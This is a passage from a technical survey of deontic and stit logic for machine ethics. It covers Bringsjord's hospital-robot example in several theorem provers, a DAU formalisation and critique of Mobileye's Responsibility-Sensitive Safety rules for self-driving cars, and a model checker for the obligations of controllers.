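Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined hospital in 2020, then fourteen years in the future. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover gradually. Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs a very costly drug. Robot 1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists, and robot 2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money.

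There are four candidate codes. The last column shows what happens if the robots obey:

| Code | Duties | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **J** | Robot 1 ought to end life support | Life support ends, and the drug may or may not be late |
| **J\*** | As J, and robot 2 ought to delay the drug | Life support ends and the drug is late |
| **O** | Robot 2 ought to ensure that the drug is not delayed | The drug is on time, and life support may or may not end |
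| **O\*** | As O, and robot 1 ought to ensure that life support does not end | Life support continues and the drug is on time |

The example also ranks four outcomes from best to worst: life support continues and the drug is on time (+!!), life support continues but the drug is late (−), life support ends but the drug is on time (−!), and life support ends and the drug is late (−!!). Bringsjord and colleagues use symbols instead of numbers so that the ranking does not look utilitarian.

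The prover then checks, for each code, whether (+!!) follows. It follows only from O\*. O says that robot 2 ought to ensure that the drug is on time, and O\* adds that robot 1 ought to keep the life support going. If both robots do what they ought, the ranking yields (+!!). It does not follow from O alone because robot 1 might still end the life support.

Inferring what the robots do from what they ought to do requires an extra premise. Where ⊙P means "the robot ought to see to it that P", the premise is that the robot sees to it that P whenever ⊙⊙P is true. Bringsjord and colleagues call such doubled duties "stringent" and consider them more demanding than ordinary ones. In Horty's logic, however, ⊙⊙P and ⊙P are equivalent. An agent's present duties are settled, and everything settled is a duty, so ⊙P implies ⊙⊙P. Conversely, "ought" implies "can", so ⊙⊙P implies that ⊙P is possible, and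 a duty that is possible at a moment is settled at that moment. The premise therefore amounts to assuming that the robots meet all their duties.

Bringsjord and colleagues liken the premise to a theorem of modal logic, that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. The comparison supports the step from ⊙⊙P to ⊙P, but not the further step to the robot's doing P, because an agent that performs a dominated action can leave a duty unmet. So the proof shows what would happen if the robots obeyed O\*, and somebody still has to show that their software and motors make them obey it.

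The example also compares whole codes, without applying the rule that a robot may act only if it can prove its action is permitted. Under O\*, each robot could prove that it may do what it ought to do, because a duty implies a permission. Under O, robot 1 could prove neither that it may end the life support nor that it may continue it, so it would have to stop and ask its overseers. This would do no harm, because the life support would stay on. But if robot 2 lacked a proof and stopped to ask, the drug would be late. In stit terms, waiting for the overseers is itself an action, which the code may forbid.

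### The same case in other provers

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, expressed the hospital case in standard deontic logic. They translated this into a description logic, a logic for defining classes of things and the relations between them, and then into input for a theorem prover called Hyper. To test O\*, they added the statement that (+!!) is false in some acceptable world. Hyper derived a contradiction in 0.048 seconds, or 2.596 seconds including the last stage of translation. Another reasoner, Pellet, took 2.548 seconds.

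Furbach and colleagues conclude that the best outcome "will come to pass" under O\*. The contradiction they derive shows only that this outcome holds in all acceptable worlds, which means that it *ought* to come to pass. This conclusion is weaker, but it doesn't require assuming that the robots obey. They also replace "robot 1 ought to end life support" with "it ought to be that robot 1 ends life support", which is the Meinong–Chisholm reduction again. The replacement is harmless here because each robot fully controls its own action, but Horty's gambler example shows that it can go wrong elsewhere.

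A third version, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, in *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, uses a stit logic in a knowledge-base system called IDP. Instead of deriving theorems from axioms, IDP takes a finite description of a situation and computes which formulas are true in it. The description ranks the four outcomes twice, by utility and by moral rules against killing and causing harm:

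| Outcome | Utility | Rank by moral rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Life support continues, drug on time** | 0 | Best |
| **Life support continues, drug late** | 1 | Tied in the middle |
| **Life support ends, drug on time** | 0.5 | Tied in the middle |
| **Life support ends, drug late** | 1.5 | Worst |

The robots should end the life support and delay the drug if only utility counts. Baniasadi and colleagues put the moral rules first and use utility to break the tie, which gives the order in the table from top to bottom. They conclude that both robots ought to refrain from harm.

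For robot 1 this follows from their definitions, but for robot 2 it doesn't. The definitions compare choices by their whole sets of outcomes, the test that failed for the student deciding whether to study. Depending on what robot 1 does, robot 2 gets the first or third outcome in the table if it delivers the drug on time, and the second or fourth if it delays. The third is worse than the second, so neither choice is better and robot 2 has no duty to deliver the drug. Under Horty's state-by-state comparison, robot 2 does have this duty, because delivering on time is better whatever robot 1 does.

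### Cognitive calculi and robot demonstrations

Stit logic leaves out intentions, which matter to many people when they judge a case like robot 1's. Bringsjord's group later moved to what they call cognitive calculi, which combine natural deduction with operators for mental states and a theory of events in time. According to *Strength Factors* (2017), which adds a way to handle uncertainty, these calculi have been used to automate reasoning about false beliefs and about giving in to temptation.

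The best-developed ethical application is *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), which formalises a principle about actions with both good and bad effects. Roughly, the doctrine may allow harm as a side effect of doing good but never as the means. It would forbid killing a patient for organs, even to save five people, because the death would be the means of saving them. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated scenarios that psychologists had used to test whether people follow the principle. Engineers can build a system around the doctrine or add a layer that checks an existing system against it, including a neural network, provided that the existing system exposes the few parameters the check needs.

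The group has also worked with physical robots. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab reports that a robot called Cogito passed the mirror test, in which a subject has to recognise itself. Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues defend such work in *Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*, arguing that moral competence requires self-consciousness. Even if they are right, a robot that recognises itself may still neglect a patient, so these demonstrations are little evidence that proofs can govern a robot's conduct on a hospital ward.

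### What a proof passes on from its premises

A proof is only as authoritative as its premises. If the hospital adopted J\*, the same prover would show just as rigorously that robot 1 ought to end the life support. People ranked the outcomes, and the prover only calculated that O\* is the code that leads to the one they ranked first. Baniasadi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to ethicists to justify the rankings. In another of their examples, a care robot has to give an elderly woman her medicine just as a fire alarm sounds. It gives the medicine first if moral rules have priority, and calls the fire brigade first if utility does.

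Errors can also enter in translation between English and formulas. The formula for J\* gives robot 2 the duty to delay the drug, but Bringsjord and colleagues' English gloss gives that duty to robot 1. The IDP program similarly swaps two of the utilities shown in the accompanying diagram. Neither error affects the verdict about the hospital, but no prover would have caught them, because each version is well-formed.

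Errors can also come from the facts, especially when many machines supply them. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider robots that report their findings to an "adjudicator" agent, and they call inconsistency "a virtual guarantee" there. This is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs of permission, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one sensor reports that a door is open and another that it is shut. If the robot adds both reports to its premises, it can prove that it may do anything. The adjudicator therefore has to weigh the competing arguments before it draws a conclusion.

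Contradictory duties have the same effect. If the overseers adopt both O and J\*, robot 2 ought to deliver the drug on time and also ought to delay it. Horty's logic rules out such a conflict, so the premises are inconsistent, and robot 1 can prove from them that it may end the life support.

Automated provers are good at finding such faults before anybody relies on a code. The prover Hyper showed in 0.03 seconds that one translation of Chisholm's puzzle is inconsistent. A person can easily see this in the puzzle's four sentences, but would struggle to in a code of a thousand. Provers can also check philosophical arguments. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle, and automated provers revealed hidden problems in the argument. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) implements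 Kant's ethics in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and tests how faithful the program is to the philosophical literature. These tests don't address whether a robot should follow Kant.

Isabelle/HOL is also the basis of LogiKEy, a method in which users define a deontic logic inside the proof assistant and then apply its existing tools. They can therefore compare several deontic logics for a robot without writing a new prover for each. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) uses the method for teaching.

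### Broken and conflicting duties

Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their 2006 method does not cover what a robot should do after someone violates a duty. Such cases would arise even if robots never violated a duty, because the people working with them would. More recent programs handle these cases by allowing a duty to be overridden.

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses answer-set programming, in which a program is a set of rules and each solution is a set of facts that fits them. The paper treats an obligation as a constraint that rejects every solution in which the obligation is unmet, unless a stated condition switches the constraint off. In the cottage example, the presence of a dog switches off the ban on dogs, and the program then requires a warning sign. That solution does not mark the dog as a violation, which is the worry Shea-Blymyer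 raised about releasing owners from a ban.

A longer example does record failures. Jones has borrowed a friend's car and ought to return it, if possible by noon and with the battery as full as before. In one version he falls ill at 8 and returns the car at 14:00. The program accepts this, records that he missed the deadline, and prints a tree of reasons that traces the failure to his illness. But if he keeps the car without an excuse that the program recognises, the program has no solution, so a robot working with Jones would get no guidance about what to do next.

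Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, allow the same action to be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each norm has a weight, and the agent chooses the decision whose violations have the smallest total weight. Yara could not both return the hammer and collect the parcel before noon, so she would break the promise with the lower weight. Similarly, Robot 2 would deliver the drug if its duty to relieve pain had more weight than its duty to save money.

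Norms in this logic can depend on what an agent believes. Engesser and Ciabattoni distinguish the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts, and state conditions under which the two coincide. Under these conditions, an agent can find the best decision with existing software for MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying the greatest possible weight of constraints. Obligations apply only to simple statements, not to combinations such as "mail it or burn it", so Ross's paradox can't arise. A drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights, and so decide how large a saving would justify leaving a patient in pain.

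### Slow proofs and failed searches

Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot's code and facts to total no more than about four million formulas, and pointed out that computers could already reason over that many fast enough. Hyper's times are encouraging for a tiny example, though most of the 2.6 seconds went on translation. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel nearly four metres in that time. Engineers can translate the code in advance, but the robot still has to deal with new facts as they arrive.

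Bringsjord and colleagues translate their logics into first-order logic, which is undecidable, so some searches would never end even with a faster prover. Murakami showed that Horty's logic is decidable, but this helps only if the robot's code and facts can be expressed in that logic, and Bringsjord and colleagues note that even Asimov's first law needs a more expressive one. In practice the robot would need a time limit, and a search that reached the limit would leave open whether a proof existed.

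In both cases the robot would have to stop and consult people. This is reasonable for a robot carrying laundry, but a car halfway through a lane change has no neutral way to stop acting. Its designers would need to prove beforehand that some fallback, such as returning to its original lane, is permitted in every situation the car can enter.

Bringsjord and colleagues answer the objection that the method will not work for every robot by saying that it covers only robots for which people can formulate an ethical code. They recommend that nobody build robots for life-or-death situations where experts cannot express the governing principles in clear English.

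## Translating a rulebook for self-driving cars into the logic

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to state, in clear English, rules for how self-driving cars should behave in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems for cars, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Shea-Blymyer and Abbas later translated several of the rules into DAU to find out what follows from them.

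### Five rules and a safe distance

RSS is an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. Its five rules are roughly these:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not be reckless when cutting in.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

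Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues back each rule with mathematical definitions. For the first, they calculate the shortest safe gap between two cars. Let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case they consider reasonable, the front car suddenly brakes at a rate b_max. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at a rate a during that time, and then brakes at a rate b_min. The safe gap is

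d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, and a, b_min and b_max are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then about 40 metres.

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make a "proper response". Once its response time is over, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front, provided the front car never reverses or brakes harder than b_max. They extend the definitions to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and blocked views, and prove that no collisions would occur if everybody complied.

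The rules aim to ensure that a car never causes a collision. They do not promise that it will never be in one, since a car surrounded by others cannot stop them from hitting it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as more about breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check than about how to drive.

The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than b_max, but a real car may. Setting b_max to infinity would remove this risk, but every driver would then have to treat the car ahead as stationary, and the gap in the example would grow to 65 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to choose the parameters.

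Researchers still build on RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to cars that offload some driving functions, and *ScenePilot* (2026) relaxes its intentionally conservative distances to generate dangerous test scenarios. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety*, a Chinese industry standard takes its definitions of safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response from RSS. Mobileye (2026) also reports that its system accounts for over 60% of valid German permits for testing Level 4 cars, which drive themselves under defined conditions.

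The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) also planned to start from RSS when it began work on a standard, as Tom's Hardware reported in *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. Its working group then reviewed several rival models, according to a status report by IEEE (2021). The published standard (IEEE 2022), which remains in force with a 2025 amendment, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that any safety model should take into account, but does not prescribe RSS. The working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

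### Two versions of "do not hit the car in front"

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave speeds and distances out of their translation. They want conclusions about the part of the software that chooses manoeuvres, whatever equations describe the car's motion. With H for "the car hits the car ahead", they give two versions of the first rule:

- **RSS1:** ⊙[α cstit: ¬H]. The car ought to see to it that it does not hit the car ahead.
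- **RSS1r:** ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: H]]. The car ought to refrain from ensuring that it hits the car ahead.

These are DAU's two forms of prohibition, and they differ when the outcome is inevitable. If a crash has become unavoidable, RSS1 no longer holds. RSS1r still holds, but any action the car takes complies with it.

In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wrote that RSS1 "cannot be met" when a crash is unavoidable, and preferred RSS1r for that reason. In 2021 they correctly treat RSS1 as lapsing instead, and they count this in its favour because the car's objectives then update automatically. This lapsing is less helpful to a crash investigator. Neither formula marks a violation at the moment when the crash becomes inevitable, so the investigator has to look back to a time when the car could still have stopped.

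Both versions also have trouble with tailgating. A car that follows five metres behind another at 20 metres per second will hit the front car if that car brakes hard, but not if it drives on. Tailgating doesn't guarantee a collision, so RSS1r allows it. RSS1 would forbid it, but RSS1 is true only if every undominated action guarantees that there is no collision. If tailgating saves time whenever the front car drives on, keeping a safe distance does not dominate it, and the car has no duty to guarantee that there is no collision. The dominance ought left the same gap at the blind corner.

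The original RSS avoids the problem by requiring the car to brake when the gap becomes too short, which is within its power. In stit terms, the assumption about b_max removes some histories from the tree. In the remaining histories, a car that starts at a safe distance always has an action that guarantees it will not hit the car ahead. The DAU version leaves out the distances, so it loses the part of RSS that turns "do not hit" into something one driver can ensure.

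The second rule loses its content in a similar way. Let G mean "now and at every later moment on this history", ψ "the car cuts in without being reckless" and ψ_r "the car cuts in recklessly". The rule becomes ⊙[α cstit: G((ψ ∨ ψ_r) → ¬ψ_r)], meaning that whenever the car cuts in, it does not do so recklessly. This simplifies to ⊙[α cstit: G¬ψ_r], "never cut in recklessly", which leaves "recklessly" undefined. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define it using a safe sideways distance.

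Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague to formalise. The short English versions are vague, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define both rules. The fourth requires a car to allow for road users hidden behind any obstruction and moving at any reasonable speed. The fifth requires a car to take an evasive manoeuvre when another driver fails to respond properly, provided there is one that respects the car's duties to everybody else.

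### Right of way on a wet road

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had the most difficulty with the third rule. Let p mean "α drives through the area where the cars' paths cross" and Y "everybody else gives way to α". A car takes the right of way if it drives through when somebody else has not given way, so a natural first version is ⊙[α cstit: ¬(p ∧ ¬Y)]. This is equivalent to ⊙[α cstit: ¬p ∨ Y], "α ought to see to it that α stays out or everybody else gives way".

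Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if α ought to see to "A or B", and A is false on every history, then α ought to see to B. This is because every undominated action guarantees "A or B" and A never holds, so every undominated action guarantees B. Now suppose that α is skidding towards a junction on a wet road and cannot stop. Then "α stays out" is false on every history, so α ought to see to it that everybody else gives way.

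The theorem is correct, but it implies this strange duty only if the original duty is still in force during the skid, and usually it isn't. If another driver can refuse to yield, no action of α guarantees Y, so α can no longer guarantee "¬p or Y" either, and the original duty lapses. The problem arises when engineers require the rule to hold at every moment, as they might with a rulebook. During a skid, the rule can then be true only in a model where the car can force everybody to yield.

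Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replace the first version with one they consider more passive, ⊙[α cstit: G(¬g → ¬p)], where g stands for "α has the right of way". Under this version, α ought to see to it that it never drives through without the right of way. They also give the drivers a group duty to grant one of their members the right of way, because otherwise they could all comply by waiting forever.

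This repair does not fully work, because ¬g → ¬p is equivalent to g ∨ ¬p, so the same theorem applies. If the rule holds during the skid, α ought to see to it that it has the right of way. The deliberative operator offers a better repair: ⊙[α cstit: G(¬g → ¬[α dstit: p])]. A car without the right of way must not *see to it* that it drives through. During the skid, p is inevitable, so [α dstit: p] is false and the car complies without anybody having to yield. A driver who could stop but chooses to drive through still breaks the rule.

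The translation also reveals an ambiguity in "has the right of way". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate the rule with a car that has a green light while another car is stuck in the junction. The first car has priority, but it must still brake if it has enough distance. If g means "the traffic rules give α priority", the formula allows the car to drive into the stuck one. If g means "the others have in fact left the way clear", the car has to stop. The second meaning is closer to RSS, and a programmer who chose the first would make the car dangerous even though the formula is correct.

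### Assertive driving as a permission

Overcautious cars are a problem too. A car that changed lanes only when no other driver had to adjust would block traffic in most cities, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that standard as useless. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas turn their remark into a sixth rule, that a car doesn't have to wait for ever for a perfect gap. Let w mean "α wants to change lanes" and W "α stays out of the other lane until it has the right of way". The rule becomes a conditional permission:

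P([α cstit: ¬[α dstit: W]] / w)

This is a weak permission, so it means only that a car wanting to change lanes has no duty to ensure that it waits. The car may drive assertively, and it may also wait.

In the 2020 paper the same rule was an obligation, under which a car that wanted to change lanes ought to refrain from making sure that it waited, up to a time limit. The English version of the rule was that cars "should not" wait for a perfect gap, but the later paper changed this to "do not have to". A car that waited for a perfect gap would therefore violate the earlier rule but comply with the later one.

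Even as a permission, the sixth rule conflicts with the repaired third rule. Suppose the car wants to change lanes and could push in. If the third rule holds, every undominated action guarantees that the car never enters the other lane without the right of way, and therefore guarantees W. (This ignores the case where the car gets the right of way at the instant it moves.) W is not inevitable, because the car could push in. The car therefore has a duty to make sure that it waits, but under the sixth rule it has no such duty.

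The 2020 paper includes a result, without its proof, about models in which the third and sixth rules both hold. The result cannot be right, because in the models it describes, every undominated action contains a history that breaks the third rule, so the third rule does not hold by the definition of the dominance ought. The 2021 paper leaves the result out.

The distances in RSS suggest a way to make the two rules consistent. At a junction, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a car without priority to merge as long as the other car can stop in time, even if it has not yet slowed down. The third rule could then forbid the car to go unless others have *room to respond*, while the sixth allows it to go before they have *made way*. The translation uses the same symbol, g, for having room to respond and having made way.

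### Accidents between other cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's most serious criticism concerns accidents between other cars. Under RSS, a car works out the limit that each other car separately places on its acceleration, and obeys the strictest one. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas infer that the car need not take account of such accidents. They object that a driver can be at fault for one. For example, a driver who keeps braking may make the car behind brake too, so that a third car runs into it. A driver who darts across two lanes may startle a nearby driver into hitting another car.

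They express the objection with nested stit operators, where F is an accident between two other cars that α is in a position to facilitate:

- [α dstit: F] means that α facilitates the accident.
- [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: F]] means that α refrains from facilitating it.
- [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: F]]] means that α refrains from refraining.

On this reading, RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining from facilitating accidents. By a theorem of stit logic, this is equivalent to facilitating them, so RSS allows a car to facilitate accidents.

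The theorem holds. Suppose that F is not inevitable and that at least one of α's actions guarantees it. To refrain from seeing to F, α has to perform an action that doesn't guarantee F. To refrain from refraining, α has to perform an action that does guarantee F, and so sees to F. If F is inevitable or none of α's actions guarantees it, all three formulas are false.

The weak point is the first line of the list, because [α dstit: F] means that α *guarantees* the crash, whereas in ordinary language facilitating an accident only means making it more likely. In both examples, the other drivers normally have choices. The driver behind may have left enough room, and the startled neighbour may hold the wheel steady. If any of them can prevent the crash, the independence of agents implies that α cannot guarantee it. In the stit sense, α then neither facilitates the accident nor refrains from facilitating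 it, so the argument does not apply. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's conclusion depends on their assumption that α can bring about the accident.

Their reading of RSS is also too harsh. The remarks they cite are about calculation. If a car also had to speed up for somebody approaching from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once. Considering the other cars one at a time avoids such contradictions. Other parts of RSS protect third parties. A car must not brake harder than b_max, cut in without a safe distance, or avoid one accident by causing another. Darting across two lanes would often break the rule on cutting in. RSS allows repeated gentle braking, but this leads to no crash if the drivers behind respond properly.

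Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe a real gap, however. A red car approaches a blue car that is standing still in the road. A yellow car follows the red car at a safe distance but can't see the blue car because the red one blocks its view. At the last moment the red car swerves, and the yellow car hits the blue one. The yellow car is not responsible, since it could assume that the red car was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The red car did break that rule, but it was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find it unclear whether it can be blamed.

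The stit formula does apply here. If the yellow car had no room to stop or swerve, the red car's swerve guaranteed the crash. The crash was also avoidable, because the red car could have stayed in its lane and hit the blue car instead. So the red car saw to it, in the dstit sense, that the other two collided. Few people would say it ought to have stayed in its lane. It would be fairer to blame the red car for coming too close to the blue car to stop in the first place.

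### Rules for checking a recorded drive

Many researchers formalise traffic rules in temporal logic, without an "ought" operator. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll wrote rules for dual carriageways in linear temporal logic and evaluated them on a public dataset. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites similar work on interstates and intersections, and on monitoring cars as they drive. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas mention a version of RSS in signal temporal logic, which handles measured quantities such as speed.

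A monitor takes one history, the recorded drive, and checks whether a formula such as G(¬g → ¬p) is true of it. If the car drove through a junction without the right of way, the monitor records when. This requires no values and no model of what other drivers might have done, so it suits a regulator with a large collection of recorded drives. But because a single history contains no alternatives, the monitor cannot distinguish a car that skidded through the junction from one that could have stopped, and it does not work out what the car ought to do next.

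In the 2020 paper's example of what DAU adds, a car is behind a slower one and can either stay in its lane or overtake in the oncoming lane. Staying has the higher value because it avoids the risk of a head-on collision, so the car ought to stay. If it pulls out anyway, moving back becomes the better option, and it ought to do so within two time steps. Both duties follow from one assignment of values. In temporal logic, a designer would have to write the second duty as a separate rule, such as "if there is oncoming traffic, change lanes".

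The designer still has to find values that produce the right duties, which may be harder than writing the rules. Values can also produce unintended duties. For example, if the car happens to use less energy on every history where it stays in its lane, using less energy also becomes a duty.

Engineers can find some faults in a rulebook without deontic operators. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes modelling traffic rules as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and running them in parallel to find conflicting rules. DAU is more useful when the fault concerns what a driver can control, as in the skid.

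### From the formulas to the road

Formalising a rulebook is an inexpensive way to find its ambiguous words and unwanted consequences before anybody builds a car that depends on it, but it provides no evidence about how a car will behave. All of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's results on RSS concern formulas, and somebody still has to define terms such as "reckless" and "has the right of way" so that software can apply them to sensor data.

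*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) is more realistic because it includes the cars' continuous motion. It uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the RSS rules prevent collisions between cars travelling along a lane. The proof also holds for Python code generated from the model, which can then be tested in simulation. Monitors derived from the model check whether the simulated cars move as the proof assumes. The proof does not cover sideways movement, and like the original one it does not hold if the car in front brakes harder than b_max. It also does not protect against faulty measurements. A car that measures a 30-metre gap as 45 metres will not brake when the rule requires it to, even if its software follows the rule.

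## Checking whether a controller has an obligation

Unlike a traffic rulebook, a controller (the software that chooses a machine's actions) may contain no written duties, but its designers usually give it numbers that score outcomes. In DAU, duties follow from such numbers, so engineers can compute what a finished controller ought to do by its own scoring.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check obligations by model checking, an automatic test of whether a formula is true of a given system model. They published the first model checker for DAU with their 2020 analysis of RSS, and extended it to conditional duties in 2021. Their checker tests whether a car has a duty not to collide, whereas an ordinary model checker can test whether the car ever collides.

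### Having an obligation and meeting it

A machine's duties depend on the values its model assigns to histories, while its behaviour determines whether it meets them. At the blind corner, if the history where both parties wait has value 10 instead of 6, the robot has a duty to wait and violates it by going. With the original values, it has no such duty. A cautious robot with those values might still wait and never hit anybody, so testing its behaviour would reveal no problem, even though its values don't require it to wait.

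Shea-Blymyer and Abbas divide the work between a system designer, who makes sure that the system has the right obligations, and a control engineer, who then builds a controller that meets them. The designer has to go first because there is no point in building a controller that meets the wrong obligations.

In DAU, a machine that always performs undominated actions meets all its duties, so a perfect optimiser never violates a duty, whatever its values. A certificate that it "meets all its obligations" is therefore useless until someone has checked what those obligations are.

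### How the checker works

The checker takes as input a stit automaton, which is a finite set of states joined by transitions. Each transition has a numerical weight and a label for the action that can cause it. One action may have several transitions out of the same state, because chance and other agents also affect the outcome. Every infinite run of the automaton is a history, and all the runs from one state form a stit tree.

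A rule for combining weights gives each run its value. It might take the smallest weight along the run, the long-run average, or a discounted sum, in which later weights count for less. The checker then proceeds in four steps:

1. For each action available in the current state, build a copy of the automaton in which the first step has to be that action.
2. Find the best and the worst value of any run in each copy.
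3. Discard every action whose best value is below the worst value of some other action.
4. For each action that is left, use an ordinary model checker to test whether the formula is true on all runs that start with it. If it always is, the machine has the duty.

Suppose a robot crossing a station concourse comes up behind a slow walker. It can wait, follow or overtake, and the walker may walk on or turn round. Each weight is the gap in metres between the two of them. After the first step they stay ten metres apart for ever, and the value of a run is the smallest gap along it:

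| | Walker walks on | Walker turns round | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 9 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| **Follow** | 7 | 4 | 4 to 7 |
| **Overtake** | 5 | 1 | 1 to 5 |

The checker discards overtaking because its best value, 5, is below the worst value for waiting, 6. It does not discard following, whose best value is 7. Waiting and following both guarantee that the robot does not pass the walker at the first step, so the robot ought to see to it that it does not pass. It has no obligation to stand still, because following does not guarantee that it stands still.

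This last verdict is wrong by DAU's definition. The dominance ought compares actions state by state, and whichever way the walker moves, waiting leaves a wider gap than following. If the walker's move is a choice, waiting dominates following, so the robot ought to wait. The checker returns the wrong verdict because it compares the worst case of waiting, where the walker turns round, with the best case of following, where the walker walks on.

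Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define dominance state by state, but in proving the checker correct, they compare whole ranges of values. The two methods agree only when no other agent is choosing, so that all the uncertainty is due to chance. The checker also keeps an action whose best value equals another's worst, although the definition would normally discard it.

Both mistakes make the checker keep too many actions, never too few. Any duty it finds is a real one under DAU, because a formula that holds for all the actions it keeps also holds for the undominated ones among them. But it can miss duties, and because a permission is the absence of a duty, it can also find permissions that the machine doesn't have. An engineer can therefore rely on a result that the car has a duty to yield, but not on a result that it may push in. A fairly simple repair is to record the other agents' choices on the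 transitions and compute a separate range for each combination.

The rule for combining weights can affect the machine's duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that with a discounted sum or a long-run average, the duties in a state do not depend on how the machine got there, so the checker can ignore the history of each state. With the smallest gap, the duties may depend on that history. Suppose the robot on the concourse has already passed within half a metre of somebody. If we count the whole run, no action can now bring its value above 0.5, so waiting, following and overtaking all tie, and the robot no longer has a duty not to overtake.

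The running time grows in proportion to the size of the automaton, apart from the time needed to find the extreme values, but exponentially with the length of the formula. For conditional duties, the checker also has to unroll the automaton until the condition is settled, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of steps this takes. Engineers mostly write short formulas, so this need not be a problem when they run the check at the design stage.

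### A highway controller with no duty to avoid collisions

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the checker on a published controller that lets a car merge onto a highway, cruise and leave. Its designer, Alain Girault, had shown in 2004 that if all cars use it, none collide, and each either completes its manoeuvre or safely abandons it. But in this model a reckless driver can cause a crash from every state except the one where the car has given up entering the highway.

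The automaton passes three ordinary tests: the car can get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and it has at least one future without a collision. Under the deontic tests, however, the car has no duty outside the one safe state to ensure that it never collides, or even that it does not collide at the next step, because none of its actions guarantees either.

More surprisingly, the car has no duty to avoid collisions *given that no collision ever happens*, although this conditional duty sounds like a tautology. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that the condition only limits which histories count when we rank the car's actions. The best actions must still guarantee safety on all their histories, including those where somebody rams the car, and they don't. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take the result as evidence that a logic of duty needs a proper account of agency. But the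 result also depends heavily on one detail in the definition. If the best actions had to guarantee safety only on histories that meet the condition, the duty would hold trivially, and an engineer would learn no more from it than from its absence.

They then changed the model. The car can now merge in a "civil" way, after which it always yields, or in an "uncivil" way that leaves it free not to yield. A second car is present too, and a collision happens only if the first car refuses to yield and the second drives aggressively. The results at the point where the car passes the entry to the highway depend on the weights:

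| | Original model | Second car, yielding favoured | Second car, not yielding favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duty not to collide at the next step** | No | Yes | No |
| **Permission not to wait for the right of way** | Yes, but trivially | No | Yes |
| **Permission to make sure of going first** | No | No | Yes |

The first permission is the sixth RSS rule, on assertive driving. It holds trivially in the original model because the car waits for the right of way in every run from this state and therefore cannot *see to it*, in the dstit sense, that it waits. The second permits what Shea-Blymyer and Abbas regard as aggressive driving.

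In the middle column, the car has a duty that protects people, but the duty comes from how the designers scored yielding, not from the badness of a collision. For yielding to be the only action left after the third step, its worst run has to be better than the best run in which the car doesn't yield. That best run may be one where the other driver carries on normally and nobody is delayed, so the designers had to score yielding above a harmless refusal to yield. A state-by-state comparison would require nearly the same scoring, as it did at the blind corner, where the robot had a duty to wait only once waiting carried no penalty.

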